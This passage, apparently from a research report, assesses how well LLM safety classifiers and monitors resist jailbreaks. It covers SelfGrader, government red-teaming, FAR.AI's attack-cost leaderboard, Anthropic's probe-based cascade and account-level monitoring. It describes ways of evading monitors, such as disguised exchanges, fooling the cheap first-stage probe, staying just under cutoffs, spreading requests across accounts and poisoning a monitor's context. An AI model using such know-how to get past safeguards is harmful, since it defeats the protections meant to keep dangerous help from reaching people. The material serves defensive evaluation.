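Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, report much better results for a defence of their own. SelfGrader has a language model grade each message twice from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. Each grade is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them. By default, SelfGrader combines the grades like this:

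score = 0.5 × malicious + 0.5 × (100 − benign)

SelfGrader blocks a message if its score is above 50. Suppose a harmful message gets 70 for malicious and 20 for benign, which gives a score of 75. If an adversary lowers the malicious grade to 30 but not the benign grade, the score is 55 and SelfGrader still blocks the message. Using both grades also reduces false positives. SelfGrader flagged about 29% of harmless prompts with the malicious grade alone and about 2% with both.

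In one adaptive test, researchers searched for additions that would push each guard model towards its own "allow" answer, then attached them to existing jailbreak prompts. None of these prompts got past SelfGrader, while 47.1% got past Llama Guard. Without the additions, 1.3% of the prompts had got past SelfGrader and 56.2% had got past Llama Guard. The additions made the attack slightly less effective against Llama Guard, so SelfGrader's result is not strong evidence that it can withstand adaptive attacks.

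Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the additions contributed little. They suggest that the long instructions around each message weakened the effect. The test also targeted the model's answer, pushing it toward the lowest grade, while SelfGrader acts on a score that combines two whole sets of probabilities. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, aimed their test at the exact quantity that LADE compares with its cutoff.

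Three other tests rewrote prompts repeatedly, using feedback from the chatbot and the guard. SelfGrader let through 20%, 5% and 0% of the prompts, while Llama Guard let through 46%, 56% and 81% when it checked requests. With SelfGrader, fewer prompts led to a harmful answer (6%, 2% and 0%), because the chatbot declined some of those that got through. These results are better evidence for SelfGrader than the first test, although these tests didn't target its combined score either.

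SelfGrader's performance also depends on which model does the grading, by default the chatbot itself. With Llama 3 8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.5% of prompts in six non-adaptive tests. With an older chatbot, Vicuna 13B, and a scale of only ten grades, the average was 18.5%, and 55.2% of the handwritten jailbreaks got through.

### The effect of knowing the schema or the cutoff

None of these studies measures how much knowing a guard model's output schema or cutoff helps an adversary. Young's prompts and Bassani and Sanchez's altered requests needed no such knowledge. In the adaptive tests with full access, the testers had the weights as well as the schema and the cutoff, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The weights alone could account for most of the effect, because they let a tester calculate how each small change to a message affects the score.

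*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Guessing a guard model's policy question worked as well as knowing it. A search that used a retrained model's scores succeeded on 47 of 50 items, while one without the scores succeeded on 4. The two searches also used different material, so the scores may not account for the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that an adversary gains less from knowing the exact wording of a policy than from seeing how the guard model scores each attempt. They don't show how much an adversary gains from knowing the cutoff.

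The other studies give only a rough range for how much an attacker gains from knowing the output schema and cutoff. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32 of 100 harmful requests when Bassani and Sanchez reworded them by hand without fitting them to any model, and all 100 when they used its weights to fit a four-token addition. Someone who knew only the schema and cutoff would probably do no better than someone who also had the weights, so the gain could be between 0 and 68 percentage points, which is too wide a range to help an operator decide what to keep secret.

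A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Testers of similar skill would get the same harmful requests, guard model and number of attempts. One group would know neither the schema nor the cutoff, a second only the schema, a third only the cutoff, and a fourth both. No group would have the weights, and all would see only whether the system blocked or allowed each message.

The experiment would need more prompts than most of these studies used. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed without the extra knowledge and 30% succeed with it. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 290 independent attempts in each group. With 50 per group, the number of prompts in the LADE test, the chance would be that high only if the knowledge raised the success rate from 20% to about 45%.

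## What have testers with inside access found?

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how government staff had tested safeguards the companies use, knowing more about them than any outsider could. The testers came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, the bodies that found that a false claim of human review could get past Anthropic's early classifiers. Between them, the testers had access to detailed policies, live scores and the written reasoning of safety monitors.

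### What the testers received

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, some before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests that the UK institute began in May 2025. The institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf.

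| Access | Anthropic, to both institutes | OpenAI, to the UK institute | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes | To find weaknesses before release |
| Models with less protection | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Versions without certain guardrails | To work up from easy targets to hard ones, and to see what a fully harmful answer looks like |
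| Policy | Detailed content policy, with specific prohibited requests and grading criteria | Internal guidance on biological misuse | To choose what to test |
| Design | Architecture and known weaknesses | Details of the safeguards' design | To avoid searching blindly |
| The monitor's judgement | Live classifier scores | The monitors' written reasoning | To learn more from each attempt |
| Enforcement | Not stated | Account bans and some safeguards switched off | To test parts of the system separately and without interruption |

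The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

The live scores were probably among the most useful items. Suppose a system blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. An outsider whose messages score 0.99 and then 0.55 sees two identical refusals, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the second message nearly got through. Anthropic says this access let testers refine their strategies and target their exploration better. It also helps the defender, who learns about a weak spot before anything gets past it.

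Someone who can see a guard model's live scores hardly needs to be told the cutoff, because they can roughly estimate it from a few allowed and blocked messages. This fits Kanwat's finding that seeing the scores seemed to matter more than knowing the model's exact policy question.

A monitor's score shows testers how close it came to a different verdict, and its written reasoning may reveal that it misunderstood a technical term or applied the wrong rule. OpenAI shared the reasoning so that the UK institute could find vulnerabilities more efficiently, but doesn't say how much time this saved.

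### What came of it

The most consequential discovery at Anthropic was a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that standard detection methods missed them. Anthropic restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than patching that one disguise.

Anthropic doesn't describe the new structure. It may include the later classifier that reads the request and the reply together, since the government testers had also found jailbreaks that scattered a harmful request through harmless text.

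Some of the testers' methods were tailored to Anthropic's defences, so inside knowledge must have helped with those. Others, such as ciphers, are old ideas that outsiders would try anyway. The testers also built automated systems that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met roughly once a week, and the institute retested safeguards after OpenAI strengthened them. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or policy enforcement, and others led it to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also kept a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to test its monitors.

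Several faults had little to do with the monitors' judgement. The institute found configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. That content probably never reached a monitor, in which case the taxonomy, output schema and cutoff were irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues found a similar fault, a programming error that kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. An outsider could come across either kind of fault by accident.

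Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, puts the total across the two companies at "dozens of vulnerabilities". He directs the UK institute.

The US centre did separate work on ChatGPT Agent, mostly on conventional software security. It used early access to learn how the system was built, and later found two new flaws in the released product. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. On further analysis, they found a combination that defeated those protections, including some based on AI, about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The episode is a reason to be careful with any conclusion that a known weakness can't be exploited, even one from people who know the system well.

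### Would real attackers have found the same faults?

OpenAI argues that the tests make its safeguards look easier to defeat than they are. Real attackers can't read the monitors' reasoning or the design details, and they risk losing their accounts, so some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

OpenAI reports that the UK institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system, and they set off many moderation flags in the process. A real attacker who set off that many flags would probably be noticed and eventually banned.

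That last argument depends on the bans being effective. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, calls account bans weak for now because resellers make replacement accounts cheap. OpenAI had also switched the bans off, so the testers had no reason to avoid flags, and a more cautious adversary might set off fewer. The testers set off the flags while developing the jailbreak, a stage that someone who receives a finished one from another person skips.

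Operators of open-weight guard models can rely on flags even less, because people can experiment on a private copy without alerting the services that use the model.

The argument for inside access is that it helps testers find existing faults sooner. A weakness that takes a week to find when testers can read the monitor's reasoning might take an outsider months, so the developer could fix it before outsiders find it. This argument seems right for the configuration faults but is less certain for the tailored jailbreaks, some of which outsiders might never have found.

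Informed testers found serious faults in two well-funded systems. Neither company reports how many hours the testers spent or what they would have achieved without the extra access, so the accounts don't show how much the information helped.

### Pricing the effort from outside

FAR.AI has tried to measure the effort directly, with testers who had no inside access but knew how jailbreaks work in general. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026, using the ordinary interfaces that the companies sell to developers. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, most from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program assembled 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

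There were 72 requests in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber. Timm and colleagues counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
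| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is about 245 times the $58 figure. Timm and colleagues also tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak in either.

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't optimised the choices for any model or domain, so the gain came from general experience, not from knowing a particular monitor's schema or cutoff. That experience gave no advantage against the two strongest systems.

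The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. When people checked a sample of 600 responses, they found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes.

Timm and colleagues fixed every combination in advance and excluded methods that adjust to the target's responses, so the test was not adaptive. They call the result a minimum standard that a secure system should pass, though passing doesn't prove that a system is secure. The test also covered each company's protections as a whole, including the chatbot's training to refuse, so it gives no separate figure for the guard models.

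### How FAR.AI calculates the price

Each price in the table is the amount the testers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, so they spent about $3,700 on that model.

An attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who stops at the first success. Roughly, the estimate is

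cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

The calculation assumes that the attacker first tries each candidate, meaning one combination of techniques, on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on the remaining 95 of 103 requests. If one candidate in ten passes the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 attempts, which would cost $87.50 at an invented price of 10 cents each. The actual estimate is higher when many of the successes are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

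By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 against Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against either model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where this method gives $206. The $24 figure appears to be the simple average.

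The hundredfold spread in attack costs therefore depends on the method. With the second method, Grok 4.5's median across the domains is $164, and the strongest models cost at least 87 times as much to attack. If the attacker skips the first check and tests every candidate in full, the median is $925 and the ratio falls to at least 15. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more robust than any of the ratios.

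The $14,200 figure needs more caution because it is inferred from a test in which none of 1,000 random combinations was a universal jailbreak. The estimate uses a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the true share is at most 0.3%, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average.

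This kind of bound depends as much on the size of the test as on the safeguards. Another 1,000 failed attacks would have roughly doubled it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 bound for biology as the two strongest models, so it can't be used to tell which of the four is best protected there.

### What a price shows that a success rate doesn't

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not how hard it was to find. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak for the earlier system took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the later system took more than seven hours and a new method. Yet the success rate of the institute's best jailbreak on biological misuse requests fell only from 98% to 89%.

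Protection can also vary within one product. For the same model, the institute's experts needed about five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. An open-weight model took 20 minutes. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. He credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust.

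Hours and dollars measure different things, because FAR.AI's prices cover the fees for using the models but not the expert's time or the work of building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that these prices show how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices. They also rise with a company's fees, so an expensive model looks somewhat safer than a cheaper one that is just as weak. In the random test, Grok 4.5 had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finding one in Gemini cost 4.8 times as much because its tests were also more expensive to run.

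The price of an attack also may not reflect the value of what the attacker gets. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Cunningham and colleagues had found that disguised requests made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so defenders probably shouldn't rely on it.

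### Results on newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these estimates for models released since July. In reports from November 2026, the estimated chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse.

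If attempts were independent, the chemical rates would give an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on Gemini 4 Neon and 49 on GPT-6.2 Astra. However, a single success is far less useful than a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. The figures can't be placed on FAR.AI's scale.

Results for one model can also differ sharply between testers. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, including cyber. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the known ones before release, and the institute expected further testing to find similar methods. A few months earlier, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team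 needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

The fixes may explain part of the difference, since FAR.AI tested the released model. The methods probably explain more, because FAR.AI tried combinations fixed in advance, while the institute's team looks for new attacks on the system it is testing. Gleave himself estimates in The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest systems. The $14,200 bound applies only to an attacker who keeps drawing from FAR.AI's list, and someone who learns from each refusal may pay much less.

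## Which defences keep working when the design is known?

Some defences fail as soon as an adversary learns how they work, but others keep most of their value because they leave fewer mistakes to exploit or make the search for mistakes laborious and easy to notice. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is an unusually well-documented example. In January 2026 the company published the design and red-teaming results for four successive systems, so readers can examine what each change contributed.

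### Judging a reply together with its request

Anthropic's previous system used two separate classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read only the chatbot's reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that adversaries could exploit this separation by getting the chatbot to phrase its reply so that it seemed harmless when read without the request.

Better training could not have fixed this, because the reply classifier lacked the information it needed. "Double the amount and repeat every four hours" is harmless advice about watering a lawn but could be deadly advice about a medicine. A classifier that reads only that sentence has to give it the same score in both cases.

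The new system uses an exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the reply. It first judges the request alone. Then, as the chatbot writes, it judges each new batch of tokens together with the request and the reply so far. This makes a disguise much harder to use, even for an adversary who knows how the classifier works, because the request has to explain the disguise to the chatbot and the classifier reads the same explanation. A disguise may still work if the chatbot, which is usually the larger model, can follow an explanation that the classifier can't.

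Cunningham and colleagues reused their existing request classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the replies as well. This suggests that the improvement came from the extra context, but the old reply classifier was a smaller model, so some of it may have come from the larger model size. Running the larger model on every reply also increased the safeguards' compute use by half.

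### Making the stronger check affordable

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic reduced the compute needed by having a small classifier read every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

In the first version of this cascade, the smaller classifier was a language model about a third the size of the stronger one, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller one uses 0.33 units on every exchange, and the stronger one adds an average of 0.10. The smaller classifier therefore accounts for about 77% of the 0.43-unit total.

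The final system replaced the small language model with a probe, which uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic. Total compute falls to about 0.055 units, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to computing requirements, compared with 23.7% for its first classifiers.

An adversary who knows about the cascade can concentrate on the probe. The stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe lets pass, so fooling the probe thoroughly enough defeats both. The cascade's robustness therefore depends heavily on how hard the probe is to fool.

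### What a probe reads

As a chatbot processes text, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers representing the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high z means the activations resemble those that harmful exchanges produced in training.

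The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplying and summing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model used as a classifier would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

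Training the probe was harder because each label covered a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Most harmful exchanges begin innocently, so if training had treated every token in them as harmful, the probe would have learned to score ordinary openings as harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each position in the text in proportion to exp(z), so that training concentrates on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. A position with a z of 3 counts about 55 times as much as one with a z of −1. The weighting heavily penalises confident false alarms in harmless exchanges, which is useful because a single alarm cuts off the reply. They also averaged z over 16 tokens during training. The probe missed the fewest jailbreaks with both techniques and the most with neither.

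Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than an ordinary classifier because an adversary can't easily manipulate the chatbot's internal representations. This is plausible, since a chatbot probably has to represent a harmful subject in some form to write a useful answer about it. But the red-teamers who tested the probe had only ordinary access to the protected chatbot, so their results don't show how the probe would do against someone with full access. LADE, the detector that Lee and colleagues built from a chatbot's own probabilities, also seemed hard to fool, but it missed about half of the prompts when testers had full access.

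### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

For escalated exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's value to 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose a harmful exchange has a probe value of 2.0, and an adversary finds wording that lowers the classifier's value to −1.0. The combined value is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, which gives a score of about 0.66. To bring the score below 0.5, the adversary must push the classifier's value below −2.44 or lower the probe's value too.

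A combination is useful only if its members make different mistakes. If both detectors have errors of typical size s, and r is the correlation between those errors, the typical error of the combination is

s × √(0.505 + 0.495r)

With a correlation of 0.9, the combined error is 97% of the original, so the second detector adds almost nothing. With no correlation, it is 71%. (The formula assumes that both detectors' errors are equally large and average out to zero.)

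Cunningham and colleagues compared how different detectors ranked recorded jailbreak attempts. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier were less alike than those from two separate language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more jailbreaks than either did alone, while combining the two language-model classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same data they used to measure the result, so all the combinations probably look slightly better than they are.

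The formula describes accidental errors, but an informed adversary looks for inputs on which both detectors fail. Low correlation makes such inputs rarer but doesn't rule them out. It still helps against someone who knows the design, because a weakness found in one detector is less likely to exist in the other.

### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid them for finding a single method that got answers to as many as possible. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions and each of those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

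| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

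The counts and rates come from Cunningham and colleagues. The ranges use the standard Poisson calculation for rare, independent events. One observed event is compatible with an expected count of about 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing those bounds by 198 thousand attempts gives the range in the last row.

That range includes the old system's rate of 0.019. At that rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system has the lowest measured rate, but that result alone can't establish that it is more robust than the old one.

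The evidence is somewhat stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand. If they were no more robust than the old system, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time. All three judge the reply together with the request, so this change has the best support. The data don't show whether any of the three is more robust than the others.

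The rates are also hard to compare because the campaigns differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, replaced four of the eight target questions, and shifted rewards towards methods that worked on more questions. Those changes probably helped people find broad jailbreaks. Anthropic also stopped deducting attempts from a credit allowance, which may have encouraged low-effort attempts and lowered the rate per thousand without any change in security. The protected chatbot also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

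Another measure is how long participants took to find attacks, though they reported their own hours. They found four methods that got answers to all eight questions from the old system, after an average of 27 hours. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against either of the later systems. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing in total, and the only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 of those hours to find.

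The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's result therefore reflected who was looking as well as how strong the system was. The same caution applies to test results for the final system.

These campaigns also didn't test the system against attackers with full knowledge of its design. Participants had access to the chatbot, the questions and the grading criteria, but Cunningham and colleagues don't list scores, cutoffs or weights among what participants received. The paper describing the final design came out only after the tests. The results support the claim that the system resists skilled outsiders. The claim that it would resist someone who has studied the paper depends more on the reasons each part should work.

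### What a disguise costs the adversary

An adversary who gets a disguised request past a classifier may still receive a poor answer, because the disguise can also make the model perform worse. Two disguises reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing alone would score about 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

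Even when the adversary knows the classifier's design, the chatbot loses some ability because it still has to work through the disguise. But knowing the design may help the adversary choose a disguise that preserves more of that ability. Cunningham and colleagues expect adversaries to develop such disguises, and neither of the two they measured made the reply's meaning depend on the request. Newer models may also lose less ability, according to the research that Timm and colleagues cite.

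### Why repeated flags matter

Account-level monitoring keeps a record of earlier attempts, unlike a classifier that scores each exchange separately. Someone still searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times, and each failure can leave a flag on the account.

Suppose every harmless query has a 0.05% chance of refusal, about the rate in Anthropic's December 2025 traffic. If 5,800 accounts each sent 1,000 harmless queries, only about one would get five or more refusals. An account with a 5% refusal rate would get about 50. Cunningham and colleagues used this difference when they counted attempts, including only participants with refusal rates above 5% to leave out people who might be using the programme for other purposes.

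Ordinary users don't all have the same refusal rate, however. A toxicologist whose legitimate questions trigger refusals 1% of the time would get about ten refusals in 1,000 queries. More data wouldn't correct this error, because the classifier repeatedly misjudges the same kind of work. Account-level monitoring can therefore lead to a legitimate user being suspended for refusals that were each only a small annoyance.

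An adversary who knows the cutoff might try to avoid flags by staying just under it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source tool that looks for this behaviour by keeping a running average of near misses for each source of messages. In its usual form, such an average works like this:

new average = λ × near miss + (1 − λ) × old average

"Near miss" is 1 if the latest score was just below the cutoff and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how quickly old messages lose influence. Repeated near misses therefore count as evidence of threshold gaming. If, for illustration, λ is 0.1 and the alarm is set at 0.5, seven near misses in a row set off the alarm, while one near miss in 50 messages leaves the average close to zero.

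Monitoring may raise the alarm late. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which deals with similar monitoring for other classifiers, points out that an adversary who can produce inputs near the decision boundary is probably already close to success. Monitoring can also raise false alarms over innocent repetition, such as successive stills from a security camera, which resemble each other much as an adversary's repeated queries do.

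Adding up suspicion over a conversation also fails when the individual messages look harmless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that works this way on 6,000 conversations, 2,526 of which ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of the jailbroken conversations and 15.1% of the clean ones. Most turns in the harmful conversations scored as harmless, so the total stayed low.

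### Connecting different accounts

Counting flags by account stops working if the adversary uses many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests by content instead. It scores each request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness, then converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and groups it with similar requests from all users. If a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reads several of them together and decides whether to block the latest one. A single request that scores high, but not high enough to refuse outright, triggers the same review.

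Brown and colleagues split each simulated cyberattack among several accounts and hid it in harmless traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their grouped monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while blocking something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55%. When the ratio was ten to one, the grouped monitor caught 81% to 87%, depending on its settings, and the standard one caught 75%. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large.

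A false positive rate of 1.47% would mean 14,700 wrongly interrupted conversations in every million, probably too many for a general service. An operator could send these cases to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but that takes staff and means reading private conversations. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, as the judge, so a current model might make fewer mistakes.

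Six red-teamers also attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with access to its design, its scores and the groups to which it assigned their requests. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They found ways to spread related requests over neighbouring groups, which delayed review. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed the design to address both problems.

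Some red-teamers added false classifier results and approvals to their messages to mislead the language model that reviews the groups, a tactic that Brown and colleagues call monitor-context poisoning. The monitor caught it in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the other 116. The monitor kept changing during the exercise, so these figures don't describe the final version alone. The result is still encouraging, given how much the testers could see of the defence's workings.

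The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues hadn't expected, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. A new account gives an adversary a clean history but doesn't hide the similarity between attacks. An adversary can still hide it by varying each attempt enough, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, but that takes extra work each time.

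*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about campaigns to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Imitating normal traffic slows detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as some difference from normal traffic remains and the monitor accumulates evidence over weeks. But the operator has to know what normal traffic looks like, and in one public log, a measure of similarity between ordinary accounts changed by a factor of two between periods. A campaign can also become part of the baseline if it grows gradually while the operator is still measuring normal traffic. This sharply reduced detection by every method tested.

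The same study suggests restricting a suspicious group of accounts at random times and watching whether its traffic moves to other accounts. Whoever runs the accounts can't predict the timing, even if they know the method. Ordinary customers also switch accounts when a service slows down, so the service's operator first needs to know how often they do.

### Cheap accounts and private copies

Banning accounts raises an adversary's costs only as much as replacements cost. Suppose an account costs $5, a ban follows 20 flags, and the adversary needs 1,000 flagged attempts to find a jailbreak. That takes 50 accounts, or $250. A ban after five flags raises the cost to $1,000 but also catches more people like the toxicologist. Making accounts harder to obtain, for instance by checking identities, raises the cost without lowering the number of flags. (These prices are invented, but resellers do keep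 real ones low, according to Gleave.)

An adversary who searches for a jailbreak on a private copy of the guard model triggers no flags, so the operator sees only the finished attempt. Grouping attempts by content may still help if many people then use the same jailbreak, but the first uses will look new.

### The cost in privacy

An operator can only connect related requests if it has kept them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had provided for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks consist of hundreds of small variations on one prompt, and that espionage or extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one,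 a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many customers in regulated industries objected and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed ways to look for patterns without their staff reading the content.

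OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system in which automated software examines related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide on enforcement. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can choose to share more.

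Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, with the monitoring data kept in the customer's cloud account. Alerts go to the customer's staff, who decide whether the activity was legitimate. This should work well against a thief using stolen credentials or an employee breaking the rules. It offers less protection if the customer is the adversary, so it matters which customers qualify. Connecting accounts that belong to different companies may also be harder if each company keeps its own records.

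According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default for the Fable and Mythos models in November 2026, but eligible businesses could use Fable without it until the new arrangement was ready. The real-time classifiers applied to everyone in the meantime.

### Repairing a weakness quickly

Since every known defence has some weakness, the time taken to repair one matters as well. If a new jailbreak appears on average D days after the previous one was fixed, and each stays open for R days, the share of time with an open jailbreak is

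R / (D + R)

If D is 60 days, an invented figure, the system is exposed about 23% of the time when the repair time R is 18 days and about 3% when R is two days. R includes the time before the developer learns of the problem. That can be the longest part of R if an adversary keeps the jailbreak secret, and account-level monitoring is one of the few ways to shorten it.

Anthropic had to repair Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards soon after launch because Amazon researchers had reported a way past them. The US government responded to the report with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The model was offline during the repair, so the episode doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could have repaired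 a running service.

The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, not to new ones someone might develop after learning of the patch. The update to LADE had the same limitation. Anthropic's patch also caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging.

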